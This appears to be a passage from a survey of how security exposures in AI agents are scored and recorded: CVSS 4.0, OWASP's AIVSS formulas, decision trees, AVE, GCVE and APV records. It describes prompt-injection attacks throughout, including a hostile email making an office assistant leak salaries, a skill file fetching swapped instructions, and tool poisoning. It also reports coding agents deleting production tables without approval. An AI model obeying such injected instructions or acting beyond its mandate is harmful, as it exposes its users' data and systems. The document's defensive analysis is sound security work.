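A firm that finds 20 agents capable of leaking private data must decide which to fix first, even if none of them has a CVE identifier. Most published severity scores don't help much because they describe products in general, but the current version of CVSS can also describe a firm's own systems. OWASP has extended CVSS for agents in the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS).

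### What CVSS 4.0 can express

The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) is a standard published by FIRST, a non-profit that supports security incident response teams. Its general *base* score assumes a reasonable worst case. As in the 2010 scoring system for configuration issues, a customer can adapt this score with *environmental* measures. A *threat* measure covers whether attackers already use the vulnerability.

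A customer can record how badly a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would affect it. It can also replace any base value to match its own set-up. For example, if a supplier assumes that an attack needs administrator rights, a customer who gives everyone those rights can record that the attack needs none, which raises the score.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* uses the example of a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a network device. The base score is 9.3. Putting the device behind a firewall lowers it to 8.7, and adding a system that recognises and blocks the attack lowers it to 7.7. The score stays at 7.7 if the device is also available only at certain times. Customers must make these adjustments themselves because the NVD supplies only base measures.

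Version 4.0 also rates harm to the *vulnerable system* separately from harm to *subsequent systems*, meaning any others harmed as a result. The 2010 system left this indirect harm out of its base score. CVSS 4.0 can therefore describe much of what happens when the office assistant leaks salaries. An analyst can record that the attack arrives over the network, that the attacker needs no account, and that the employee only makes an ordinary request. If the firm required approval for web requests, the analyst could record that the attack needs a deliberate action by the employee.

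The analyst must still first decide what is vulnerable. FIRST defines a system as computing logic with "a coherent function and set of security policies", which could include an assistant that a firm assembled from several products. A component that serves only one system, such as a smart speaker's dedicated database, counts as part of that system. But employees also open the firm's files without the assistant, so the file store is arguably a separate system. The theft of the salary file could then count as harm to the vulnerable system or to a subsequent one, and CVSS weighs the two differently.

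Ordinary software raises the same difficulty. In the forum discussion *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a contributor to the XWiki web platform notes that XWiki already allows some users to run programs on its host machine. Because those users can already reach the host, it is unclear whether an attack that reaches it crosses a security boundary.

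CVSS also cannot precisely represent a model that follows instructions in a hostile email only some of the time. An analyst can record that an attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control and may succeed only occasionally, but an attack that works once in 100 attempts could get the same value as one that works half the time.

### From an average to an uplift

OWASP published version 0.5 of AIVSS in 2025. It listed ten "core security risks" of agents and gave a scored example of each. An assessor rated ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy and its use of tools, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and added them up. The equation averaged the total with the CVSS base score:

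AIVSS = (base + factor total) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

The threat multiplier was normally 0.97, the value for an attack that someone had demonstrated but criminals did not yet use widely. OWASP chose a plain average so that the flaw and the agent around it would count equally.

Averaging can make a severe flaw look moderate. In one example, a malicious addition to a software library gave an attacker complete control of any machine running the agent. The base score was 9.3, but the factor total was only 1.0, so the final score was 5.0. OWASP defended this score at the time, reasoning that the flaw was a traditional one and the agent's abilities hardly made it worse.

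Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced a revision on 19 March. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* also refers to version 0.8, which appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. It replaces the average with an *uplift* that the agent's features add to the base score:

- Uplift = (10 − base) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
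- AIVSS = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

OWASP explains the change using the example of a database flaw that scores 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent could also read the stolen data, interpret it and email it to a competitor. The old average would have lowered the score for any agent with a factor total of 8 or less. In the new equation, the agent's features can only raise the score.

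The threat multiplier now applies only to the uplift. It is 1.00 if attackers are using the vulnerability, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if neither is known. The default is 0.97 because attacks on agents often consist of ordinary language, which anyone can copy. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection, and 0.67 for protection that the firm has tested and can reliably enforce.

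Both versions score the same ten risks. In the table, the base scores are those of version 0.8.

| Core risk | Example | Base | v0.5 | v0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | Hostile instructions make an agent infect internal systems | 9.4 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | An agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session | 8.7 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Cascading failures | One message causes errors in a series of agents | 7.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
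| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | An attacker takes over the agent that directs the others | 9.4 (8.3 in v0.5) | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Identity impersonation | A faked identity helps to extort a chief executive | 7.4 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| Memory and context manipulation | An employee plants false material in an agent's database | 5.8 | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| Insecure interaction with critical systems | False readings make an agent shut off a city's water | 6.9 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
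| Supply chain and dependency | A malicious library takes over the machine | 9.3 | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| Untraceability | Agents keep missing or incorrect logs | 5.3 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | An attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal | 2.1 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

OWASP (2025) also released a separate Top 10 for agentic applications that December, which draws largely on these risks.

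Version 0.5 rated four of the examples High, five Medium and one Low, while version 0.8 rates seven Critical and three High. A scale that rates almost everything as urgent doesn't help much in deciding what to fix first. However, OWASP picked these examples to illustrate serious risks, so scores in real assessments may vary more.

### The ten factors

Version 0.8 drops goal-driven planning from the earlier list and adds reliance on natural language. Its levels are roughly as follows:

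| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad and powerful |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for questions and searches, not actions | Natural language directly drives planning and tool use |
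| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Variation within strict limits | Wide variation, weak limits |
| Opacity | Complete records of its decisions | Partial records | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers within a session | Remembers across sessions |
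| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching, such as for one tool | Takes on new roles or crosses between organisations |
| Multi-agent interaction | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Belongs to a complex network of agents |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

### Scoring the office assistant

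Calculating an AIVSS score requires a CVSS 4.0 base score, which nobody has published for the office assistant. The 7.1 score for the 2025 flaw in Claude Code is a reasonable substitute because that flaw allowed a similar theft.

Suppose two assessors, Ana and Ben, each score the assistant in two configurations. In the first, it can send web requests freely. In the second, the employee must approve each request. Researchers have demonstrated similar attacks, so both assessors use a threat multiplier of 0.97.

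| | Ana: free access | Ana: approval | Ben: free access | Ben: approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tools | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Language | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Context | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Persistence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity, multi-agent interaction, self-modification | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
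| **Factor total** | 5.5 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| **Mitigation factor** | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **AIVSS** | 8.6 | 7.1 | 8.9 | 8.8 |

Ana's calculation for free access is:

1. The gap between the base score and the maximum is 10 − 7.1 = 2.9.
2. The uplift is 2.9 × 0.55 × 0.97 = 1.547.
3. The score is (7.1 + 1.547) × 1.00 = 8.647, which rounds to 8.6.

The assistant still reads mail and files by itself but cannot send anything without approval, so Ana lowers autonomy to 0.5. The uplift becomes 2.9 × 0.50 × 0.97 = 1.407, for a subtotal of 8.507. She counts approval as partial protection because people may click through the requests without reading them. The final score is 8.507 × 0.83 = 7.06, which rounds to 7.1.

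Ben disagrees with Ana about two factors. He thinks mail and files give the assistant a broad view of its surroundings, and that the firm cannot tell from its logs why the model obeyed a stranger. These differences add a full point to his factor total but only about 0.3 to the score. They disagree more about approval. Nobody at the firm has tested whether employees would notice a suspicious request, so Ben treats approval as weak protection. His score is 8.8, which is 1.7 points above Ana's.

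If the firm ran that test and employees reliably refused the hostile requests, Ana could use a mitigation factor of 0.67, and the score would fall to 5.7, which is Medium. The choice of mitigation factor can therefore change the score by almost three points, while changing the autonomy rating alone lowers it by only 0.1.

Disagreements about the factors matter more when the base score is low. Before any mitigation, a one-point difference in the factor total changes the result by about 0.06 if the base is 9.4, 0.28 if it is 7.1, and 0.77 if it is 2.1. Disagreements can also change the rating when a score is near the boundary between two severity bands. If Ana rated the assistant's tools at 0.5 instead of 1, her score with approval would drop from 7.1 to 6.9, and her rating from High to Medium.

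### Objections to the arithmetic

All ten factors have equal weight, although OWASP publishes a list of the factors that matter most for each risk. For goal manipulation, the list includes language and autonomy but not the number of other agents involved. Equal weights are a defensible starting point without data to support better ones. OWASP describes the 0.67 mitigation factor as provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their protections work.

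Even so, the mitigation factor caps every score at 6.7 when protection is strong, so no vulnerability can be rated High, however severe the flaw. Partial protection caps scores at 8.3, which rules out Critical. CVSS 4.0 has a firmer basis for its numbers. FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of values into 270 groups, and experts compared representatives of the groups to rank them by severity.

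Adding the factors also misrepresents harm that requires several abilities at once. If the firm limited web requests to a few trusted addresses that could not pass data on, the salaries could no longer leave that way. Ana could record this by lowering the rating for tools to 0.5, but the score would fall only from 8.6 to 8.5. Treating the restriction as strong protection would lower the score to 5.7, which is still Medium even though the theft can no longer happen. An experienced assessor would probably close the case rather than rely on the equation.

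The score counts some facts more than once. Approval affects both autonomy and the mitigation factor. When assessors choose the CVSS values for subsequent systems, OWASP tells them to consider every system an agent can reach through its tools, and the tools factor then counts that reach again. In the example of missing logs, the logging failure determines the base score and also earns the maximum rating for opacity. OWASP acknowledges that its ten risks overlap, but attributes this to the nature of agents, whose weaknesses often reinforce each other. That is a better reason for having overlapping risk categories than for counting the same fact twice in one score.

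OWASP warns assessors not to average scores or rank vulnerabilities by decimals within a band, because the distance between two scores has no fixed meaning. It considers 9.4 and 9.7 equivalent, for example. But the equation subtracts the CVSS score from 10, multiplies the difference and adds the result back to the score, which makes sense only if those distances have a fixed meaning. Reporting bands instead of decimals doesn't solve this, since a small difference still decides whether Ana's result is High or Medium.

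The most serious problem for exposures is the base score. The 7.1 for the office assistant is unsatisfactory because it comes from a flaw in a different product. An assessor who decided that no component was vulnerable might enter 0 instead. Ana's ratings for free access would then give 5.3, which is also unsatisfactory because it doesn't account for the stolen salaries.

If the uplift is much larger than the base score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before working on a patch. This is useful advice when most of the risk comes from the agent, but the office assistant's scores would not trigger it, because the uplift of 1.5 is much smaller than the base score of 7.1. The borrowed base score already includes the harm done by the combination of tools, so the case looks as if it needs a patch, although no patch exists.

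### How consistently people score

The curl flaw and EchoLeak show that experts can rate the same vulnerability very differently. AIVSS provides further evidence, because it has two versions that score ten similar examples. The versions share nine factors, which gives 90 pairs of ratings. The rating changed in 40 of those pairs and went up in 37 of the 40. For the malicious library, seven of the nine ratings changed.

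This shows how much room for judgement the factors leave, but it is not a clean test of reliability, because OWASP revised the definitions after receiving more than 1,000 public comments and reworded some of the examples. For the malicious library, the new equation would have given 9.4 even with the old factor total of 1.0, so the new ratings added only 0.3 points. They mattered much more for goal manipulation, where the old total of 4.0 would have given 5.2 under the new equation instead of the published 7.1.

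Version 0.8 also applies its levels unevenly. The water treatment agent gets the maximum for multi-agent interaction because it works with physical infrastructure, though the factor covers interaction with other agents. An agent that retrieves text from a database gets the maximum for self-modification, while one with tools for writing and running code gets half that score.

Addition errors can affect scores as much as differences of judgement. In version 0.5, the ratings for tool misuse add up to 7.0, but OWASP gave the total as 8.5. Seven of the ten totals were too high. Correct addition would have lowered the score for tool misuse from 8.7 to 8.0 and moved two other risks from High to Medium. The totals in version 0.8 are correct.

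In December 2025, the project asked its contributors to rank the ten risks. They put access control violations first, followed closely by insecure interaction with critical systems and goal manipulation. OWASP calls the survey an "external validation signal", but the respondents had helped develop the system. Their ranking also differs from the published scores, which put goal manipulation last. The contributors ranked general risks, whereas the scores apply to particular examples, so the difference does not prove the scores wrong.

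A survey of opinions cannot show whether agents with higher scores suffer more harm. To test this, researchers could have several assessors score the same agents independently, measure how closely the scores agree, and then attack the agents under controlled conditions. The attacks would show whether the scores predict which agents leak data, and whether they do so any better than checking if an agent has all three of Willison's abilities.

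### Choosing an action instead of a number

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method developed at Carnegie Mellon University, uses a decision tree instead of an equation. An organisation that installs patches answers questions about whether attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, how exposed the affected system is, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much the attack would harm people and the organisation's work. The answers determine whether the organisation should defer the fix, include it in scheduled maintenance, apply it sooner than scheduled, or apply it immediately. Suppliers use a different tree because they make different decisions.

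OWASP is working with industry and academic partners on an SSVC approach for agents, and has invited the public to contribute to a draft. It intends the approach's decision trees to turn AIVSS severity bands into decisions suited to each organisation. AIVSS version 0.8 produces only a score and a band.

A firm could write a simple tree for the office assistant along these lines:

1. Can strangers' text reach the agent? If not, take no action on this attack path.
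2. Can the agent open private data? If not, take no action on this path.
3. Can it send data out without passing a control that the firm has tested? If not, check again when the set-up changes.
4. Would the loss be serious? If so, restrict the agent today. Otherwise, do so at the next scheduled change.

With unrestricted web access, the assistant reaches the fourth question, and the result is to restrict it today. If the firm limited web requests to trusted addresses and tested the restriction, the assessment would stop at the third question. The tree suits this case better than the AIVSS equation because one missing ability is enough to end the path.

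Ana and Ben could still disagree about whether approval is an effective control. But they could use the tree to see exactly where they differ and what test would settle it, which they can't learn from comparing scores of 7.1 and 8.8. The agentic posture vulnerability, a type of record proposed in 2026, also doesn't use a universal score.

Trees have arbitrary boundaries too, since somebody has to decide what counts as a serious loss. They also produce many ties. If all 20 of the firm's dangerous agents reached "restrict the agent today", its staff would still have to choose where to start, for example by considering how sensitive each agent's data is or how quickly they could change its permissions.

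## 2026: proposed records for exposures in AI agents

A firm can use a decision tree to decide to restrict its office assistant today, but it still needs a record with an identifier to document the decision, carry it out and check that it worked. The 2026 proposals differ mainly in what one identifier names. Agentic Vulnerability Enumeration (AVE) numbers classes of attack. A CNA that specialised in agents would number vulnerabilities in products, as other CNAs do. An agentic posture vulnerability (APV) is a lasting condition in one organisation's own systems. If 50 firms each built the leaky office assistant, AVE would need one identifier, the specialist CNA would probably assign none, and the firms would open at least 50 APV records between them.

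### AVE: one number for a class of attack

Bawbel built AVE and also makes an open-source scanner for the files that tell agents what to do. In *Why we built AVE*, Bawbel's Saray Chak explains that researchers were using different names for the same attack, such as "tool poisoning" and "tool description injection". In 1999, Mann and Christey made the same complaint about the names for software flaws.

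Bawbel's *AVE Specification* covers MCP servers, plugins, standing instructions to a model, collections of documents that an agent searches, and *skill files*, which contain instructions for an agent. It leaves CVE to cover flaws in the software that runs agents. One skill file could need both a CVE identifier for faulty code inside it and an AVE identifier for a sentence that hijacks the agent's goals.

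The first AVE entry concerns a skill file that tells an agent to get its instructions from an external source. Chak's *Skill files are the new supply chain attack surface* describes a version in which the file sets up a data analysis assistant and tells it to fetch its operating instructions from a web address and follow them exactly. The instructions look legitimate at first, but three weeks later the attacker replaces them, and every agent with the file follows the new ones. Because the file itself has not changed, comparing it with the approved copy does not reveal the attack.

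| Field | AVE-2026-00001 |
|---|---|
| Title | Metamorphic Payload via External Config Fetch |
| Component type | Skill file |
| Affected platforms | The coding tools Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf |
| Affected registries | ClawHub and Smithery |
| Severity | 8.0, High |
| Related entries | Codes from OWASP's lists for agents and MCP, NIST's AI risk framework and MITRE's ATLAS |
| Status | Active |
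| Published | 19 April 2026 |

The specification uses this identifier for its sample record, so some of the values may be illustrative. A complete record also needs a one-sentence description of the behaviour, instructions for detecting it, at least two signs that an attack has happened, and steps to remedy it. The record has no field for a version that fixes the problem. A single record covers every wording of the attack and includes a field for the number of known variants.

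The severity score deserves little weight. Bawbel says the score uses AIVSS 0.8 but calculates it with an average, as version 0.5 did. The 0.8 equation would give 9.6 for the same numbers. Bawbel's *v0.1.0*, an early release of the scanner, rated the same attack 9.4.

Chak has called AVE "the CVE database for AI agents", but its entries describe classes of attack, so they are more like those in CWE or ATLAS. A firm can use an entry to learn what to look for, but not to determine whether its own agent is in danger, and the scanner only partly helps with that. In April 2026 Chak (2026), who also wrote *Bawbel Scanner v1.1.0*, scanned 100 popular MCP servers listed on Smithery, and 22 produced at least one finding. Six had tool descriptions with phrases such as "IMPORTANT: Do not", which an agent might treat as an order but a developer may have meant as documentation. Another rule matched the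 word "encode". Chak acknowledged that some findings were probably false positives.

Two parts of the project do deal with composition. AVE-2026-00045 describes a less trusted MCP server that gets an agent to act on a more trusted server connected to the same session, which makes the agent a confused deputy. The scanner also looks for pairs of findings that form one of 12 known attack chains. If one finding involves reading credentials and another involves sending data out, it reports a "Credential Exfiltration Chain" and lists both AVE identifiers. This resembles a small attack graph, but each link has to be a suspicious finding. If the office assistant's mail, file and web tools all had ordinary descriptions, the scanner would have nothing to pair.

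Bawbel's *Agentic Vulnerability Enumeration (AVE) Records* listed 45 classes in May 2026. Several could apply to the office assistant, so two analysts who filed it under AVE anyway could easily choose different numbers for the same leak. "Goal Hijacking via Prompt Injection" describes the stranger's email, and "PII Exfiltration Pattern" describes the loss of personal data. "Indirect Prompt Injection via RAG Retrieval" would fit if the assistant found the email by searching a collection of documents.

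Bawbel tries to prevent duplicates within its own list. Its *AVE*, a later page that lists 48 records, says contributors must open a public discussion before they receive a number and must have a working demonstration, a published exploit or an observed incident. Duplicates between lists are harder to prevent. The testing company Promptfoo has its own identifier for tool poisoning, which AVE already lists as AVE-2026-00002. Promptfoo's *Semantic Tool Poisoning* describes the company's identifier as internal and unofficial. A new list reduces the confusion only if other people use it. Bawbel currently decides which records to accept, but it promises to hand AVE to a neutral body once enough organisations have adopted it.

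### A numbering authority for agents

The Cloud Security Alliance took a more conventional route, announcing in April 2026 that the CVE Program had authorised it as a CNA. It had archived its own Global Security Database about two months earlier. *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) limits the initial scope to vulnerabilities in the Alliance's own software tools, so the authorisation did not cover other suppliers' agents. The Alliance's AI foundation was still organising work with existing CNAs on how to coordinate reports about agents and on gaps in CVE and the NVD.

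The Alliance's scope could grow, as AISLE's has. AISLE, a security company, announced in August that it could now assign identifiers for vulnerabilities in third-party software that no other CNA covers (AISLE, 2026). A similar extension would let the Alliance handle agent frameworks and MCP servers from small projects without a CNA of their own. Its staff might also write better records than a general CNA would, for instance by noting which models and permissions an attack depends on.

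However, a specialist CNA would still have to follow CVE's rules, so it should not assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities in an assistant that a firm assembled for its own use. Expertise in agents would help with the cases that CVE already accepts in principle, but it would not widen what CVE accepts.

### Whether GCVE could carry such records

GCVE has fewer obstacles of this kind. It republishes CVE records, but it also runs a decentralised system in which many numbering authorities issue identifiers and publish their own records. Users find those records through a shared directory, as GCVE (2026) explained in May. An authority could number a pattern of exposure without first persuading a central board to change a worldwide definition.

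The record format can also be extended. In June, GCVE (2026) published version 1.2 of an extension for marking vulnerability information that AI helped to write. Programs that do not support its extra fields can safely ignore them. This extension does not cover exposures in agents, but somebody could define another with fields for an agent's tools, reachable data and enforced controls.

GCVE's most promising feature for recording exposures is the *sighting*, a short statement that links an observation to a vulnerability identifier. The format that GCVE (2026) added in July lets an observer report an exploit, the explicit absence of one, or a successful or failed attempt at patching. Each sighting belongs to one observer at one time, so two observers can disagree without either being wrong. This suits exposures well because whether an agent can send out private files depends on the firm and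 the date, unlike whether curl 8.20.1 contains the fix, which has the same answer everywhere.

Suppose an authority published a record for "an agent that reads strangers' mail, opens private files and sends web requests to any address". A firm could then publish one sighting when it found the pattern and another after removing it. But the first sighting would tell attackers where to send their emails. The firm could safely publish only the second, and even that would reveal something about its systems. GCVE could therefore carry public descriptions of exposures fairly easily, but firms would have to keep their unrepaired cases private. Decentralisation also makes duplicates more likely, because independent authorities could number the same pattern without noticing.

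### APV: a lasting condition in one deployment

Private cases are the subject of the APV proposal. A *posture*, as Salomon and colleagues use the word, is the whole arrangement around an agent, including its tools, credentials, connections, approval settings and logs. A posture is an APV if it meets four conditions:

1. The arrangement lasts beyond a single event.
2. It applies to at least one kind of task that the organisation approves or routinely expects.
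3. The agent can cause a consequential effect.
4. That effect goes beyond what the agent has a mandate to do, lacks a check that ought to come first, or would leave too little evidence for the organisation to govern the agent's power.

The office assistant meets all four. Its tools stay connected from day to day, and summarising mail is its normal job. Nobody authorised it to send the salary file to a stranger, but it can, and no one has to approve the request.

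The first three conditions keep the category from covering every imperfect setting. A permission that expires with the session fails the first, a danger that arises only from a bizarre request fails the second, and an action that a control reliably blocks fails the third. Missing logs count only if the agent has serious power and the gap would prevent the organisation from, for example, working out who caused an effect or how far it spread. Unlike the attack graphs of 2002, the definition does not require an attacker.

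The fourth condition depends on the *mandate*, meaning what the agent may do for the current task. Salomon and colleagues treat the mandate as a collection of evidence, including the user's instructions, work tickets, company policy and approved exceptions, so that security staff do not have to guess what a user intended. The evidence may support a particular effect, contradict it or leave its status unknown.

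Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send this month's sales figures to the firm's accountants. The instruction supports sending them. A policy that salary data must stay inside the firm would contradict attaching the salary file. If no policy covers customer lists, the status of sending one is unknown, and a person has to review the action. The firm's earlier approval of the web tool does not settle these cases, because it does not authorise everything the tool can do. Evidence can also conflict, as when a manager asks for something that policy forbids, so an organisation needs rules for which source prevails.

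Salomon and colleagues describe six recurring patterns, which they drew from field observations and existing guidance. They acknowledge that the patterns overlap and do not cover everything. Each comes with a way to check that a repair has worked:

| Pattern | What is wrong | How to check the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe agency configuration | The agent has too much freedom for the systems it can reach | Repeat the high-impact actions, which should now fail or wait for approval |
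| Unreviewed installed capability | Plugins, skills or MCP servers add powers that nobody approved | Confirm that revoked additions cannot run |
| Over-broad connector authority | A connection allows bulk, administrative or other changes that the task does not need | Attempt calls outside the task's scope |
| Unmediated credential access | The agent can use credentials that are broader or longer-lived than the task requires | Confirm that credentials expire and that revoking them works |
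| Unobserved execution reach | The agent can act in places that produce too little evidence | Look for any remaining route without adequate records |
| Collapsed environment boundaries | Ordinary development sessions can reach live systems | Attempt to change a live system without passing the required gate |

### Two harmless commands

The proposal grew partly out of a case that Salomon and colleagues reconstructed from agent settings, session records and database logs. Three developers on one team had turned off the approval prompts that their coding agents normally showed before running commands, because the interruptions slowed their work. Their computers also held credentials that gave access to the company's production databases.

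Two of the agents ran DROP TABLE, a command that deletes a database table, on production systems while helping to debug software. Both were temporary tables that the developer had recently created and meant to rebuild. The commands were part of the authorised work, and the company lost no production data.

A monitoring tool may well have raised an alert, since deleting a production table looks destructive. Staff would then have found that the command was harmless and closed the alert. Under the company's criteria, neither command was a security incident. Yet no control would have distinguished a scratch table from the customer accounts. A log of events would also have omitted the third developer, whose agent had the same freedom but had not yet deleted anything.

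A catalogue of failures would probably not have helped either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records of AI agent failures, including some that researchers staged as demonstrations. It assigns 350 of the records to more than one of OWASP's ten risks for agents, so it can show that several mechanisms often occur together. But it only records failures, and the two commands worked as the developers intended.

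Under the APV proposal, the company would handle the posture in five steps:

1. **Discover and validate.** Staff combine the approval settings, credentials and logs, and confirm that the agents can delete production tables.
2. **Scope and assign.** They list all three developers' configurations, record when the danger began and name the people responsible.
3. **Decide.** The company repairs the problem, reduces it, or accepts the risk for a fixed period under a named owner.
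4. **Change the posture.** Agents get read-only access to production by default. A developer who needs more must request it temporarily, and deleting a table requires a further authorisation.
5. **Verify closure.** Staff test all three configurations again and confirm that a control blocks the command or requires a separate decision first.

The exposure began once approvals were disabled and production access was in place, and it would end when either changed. A finding that listed only "approvals disabled" would omit the production access, and the same setting might be harmless on a computer with no route to live data.

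The case shows what kind of situation the record is for, but it is weak evidence for anything more. It cannot show how many companies have such postures, or that these ones would eventually have caused damage. Outsiders cannot check it, because the underlying records are confidential. The agents did useful work faster and destroyed nothing of value, but that outcome depended on which tables the developers happened to ask about. A sceptic could still read the case as a success, though two good outcomes are far too few to establish that the risk was low.

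### An APV record for the office assistant

The minimum record has eight fields. In this imagined example, the firm has given the assistant to 40 employees.

| Field | Office assistant |
|---|---|
| Identity and class | APV-014, "Mail assistant can send private files to any web address"; unsafe agency configuration and over-broad connector authority |
| Exposure window and scope | Began on 3 August, when the firm connected the web tool; last verified on 14 September; affects 40 assistants, six of which can open the salary file |
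| Mandate basis | Employees ask for summaries of their mail; policy forbids sending salary data outside; no policy covers other private files, so their status is unknown |
| Effective authority and gap | Each assistant can put the contents of its employee's files into a request to any address, and nobody checks the request first |
| Evidence | Tool settings, file permissions, firewall rules, and a test that sent a dummy file to an outside server |
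| Owner and disposition | The head of office systems will repair it by 18 September; until then, the web tool is off for the six payroll employees |
| Remediation | A firewall will limit the assistants to a short list of addresses that cannot pass data on |
| Closure evidence | To be added: the same test fails from all 40 assistants, and somebody has checked every address on the list |

Every field here can be filled in, whereas the attempted CVE record needed "N/A". The firm may not have noticed that it has never decided whether assistants may send out private files other than salaries, and the mandate field also shows this gap.

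The closure test works better if staff make the forbidden web request directly, from the same account and network position as the assistant, rather than through the model. If the firewall blocks that request, it does not matter whether the model would have obeyed a hostile email. Sending the assistant hostile emails and closing the record if it ignores them is less reliable, because a model that obeys only occasionally could ignore all of them even if nothing had been repaired. Salomon and colleagues warn that the disappearance of one kind of command does not prove that a posture has changed.

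Some facts in the record would be hard to establish for a more capable agent. An agent can find new credentials while it works, call services that call other services, or delegate to other agents. Its effective authority may then be larger than anyone has listed, and a test of the known routes would not cover the rest.

### What each kind of record can do

| Test | AVE | CVE record from a specialist CNA | GCVE record | APV record |
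|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding duplicates | Maintainers check proposals, but classes overlap | CVE has rules for counting | Independent authorities could number the same pattern | One record covers many events, with no firm rule for splitting |
| Ownership of the repair | Nobody in particular | Usually the supplier | Depends on the record | A named person in the organisation |
| Public sharing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only without identifying details |
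| Confidentiality | Holds no facts about a firm | Holds few | Sightings could expose a firm | Private, and valuable to an attacker |
| Proof of closure | None for a particular firm | A fixed version, which each customer installs | An observer can report a successful repair | New tests across everything affected |

APV is strongest on ownership and closure, although both can fail in practice. In the database case, Salomon and colleagues would name separate owners for the development platform, identities and database controls. Each might reasonably wait for the others, so an organisation would benefit from putting one of them in charge of the result.

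Duplicates are a less obvious problem for APV. It groups the two DROP TABLE commands under one posture, so staff don't have to investigate the same danger repeatedly, but it gives no general rule for when one posture becomes two. The firm could open one record for its 40 assistants, or a separate one for the six that can reach the salary file, since those need more urgent action. Either choice would work inside the firm, but comparisons between firms would be almost meaningless, because one company's 40 records might describe the same amount of danger as another's single record.

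APV records contain so much local detail that a complete set amounts to a guide to the easiest ways of attacking the organisation, and some of the agents they describe can read internal files. If the office assistant could open APV-014, a stranger could also request that record by email. The records therefore need tighter access controls than an ordinary list of maintenance tasks.

A firm could use more than one of these schemes, because their strengths and weaknesses complement each other. A public entry in AVE or GCVE could describe the general pattern and how to look for it, and each firm could cite that entry in a private APV record. Bawbel's scanner already does something similar on a small scale. A user who accepts a finding can attach a note with the AVE identifier, a reason, a reviewer and an expiry date, and Chak reports that the finding reappears when the date passes. The note covers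 one finding in one file, so it cannot represent a danger that depends on several tools and an employee's permissions.

### Whether APV is a new name for an old problem

APV can be seen as a new label for problems that organisations already know how to find and record. In the database case, switching off approvals was a misconfiguration, and giving development computers access to production was excessive privilege, both terms that security teams already use. Baldwin's Kuang was linking such facts into attack paths in 1987.

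Salomon and colleagues concede much of this. They describe APV as building on misconfiguration, excessive permission and attack paths, and their claim is about management rather than a new cause of risk. One tool might report the disabled approvals to the platform team, another might report the credentials to the identity team, and a third might report each deleted table to whoever was on duty. No team would see the whole problem. A single record would join the reports, name an owner and stay open until somebody tested the repair.

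That is a reasonable reply, but it makes the value of APV an empirical matter, and nobody has yet measured it. Salomon and colleagues also work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents and would benefit if companies came to see APVs as a distinct thing to manage. They disclose this, and their paper does not evaluate any product. They also set out four hypotheses that could count against them:

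1. A model that considers the whole posture will rank dangers more like experts do than a model that considers one setting alone. The measure is how many pairs of postures each model puts in the wrong order.
2. With the posture unchanged, giving an agent different kinds of task will produce more varieties of consequential action than repeating one kind of task.
3. Reducing an agent's authority, or adding an independent check, will prevent more varieties of risky action than a rule that recognises one action.
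4. Compared with handling alerts alone, an APV process will give more problems an owner and lead to more verified repairs, fewer recurrences and shorter exposures.

The first three predictions would be surprising if false. Experts judging how dangerous a posture is will naturally consider its parts together, so a model that combines those parts has a built-in advantage over one that uses a single setting. Read-only access to a database stops an agent from deleting tables, emptying them or changing their contents, while a rule against DROP TABLE stops only the first. Confirming these predictions would support analyzing combinations, an approach attack-graph researchers already took, but would not show that the approach needs a new kind of record.

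The fourth matters most to a company deciding whether to adopt APV, but it compares APV with closing alerts one at a time, and almost any process that requires an owner and a retest should do better than that. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary misconfiguration ticket that has an owner, a deadline and a retest. Researchers could randomly assign newly discovered postures to alerts, ordinary tickets or APV records. Six months later, testers who do not know the assignments could check which dangers remain. If APV records beat the alerts but only matched the tickets, the sceptics would be right that the name adds little, and companies could get the same benefit by filling in their existing tickets more carefully.

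## 2025 to 2026: tracking exposures inside an organisation

A firm can open a private record for its office assistant only after somebody notices that the assistant can send salaries to a stranger. To find such problems routinely, the firm has to list its agents with their tools, credentials and connections, work out what each agent can cause, and search for harmful combinations. Somebody then has to take charge of each problem, change the system and retest it. Researchers have studied several of these steps separately, but there is little evidence yet on whether the whole routine makes an organisation safer.

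### What a parts list leaves out

A *software bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of the components in a program and their versions. An AI bill of materials adds parts such as models and training data. When a CVE record reports a defect in a library, a firm can use these lists to find which of its agents contain that library.

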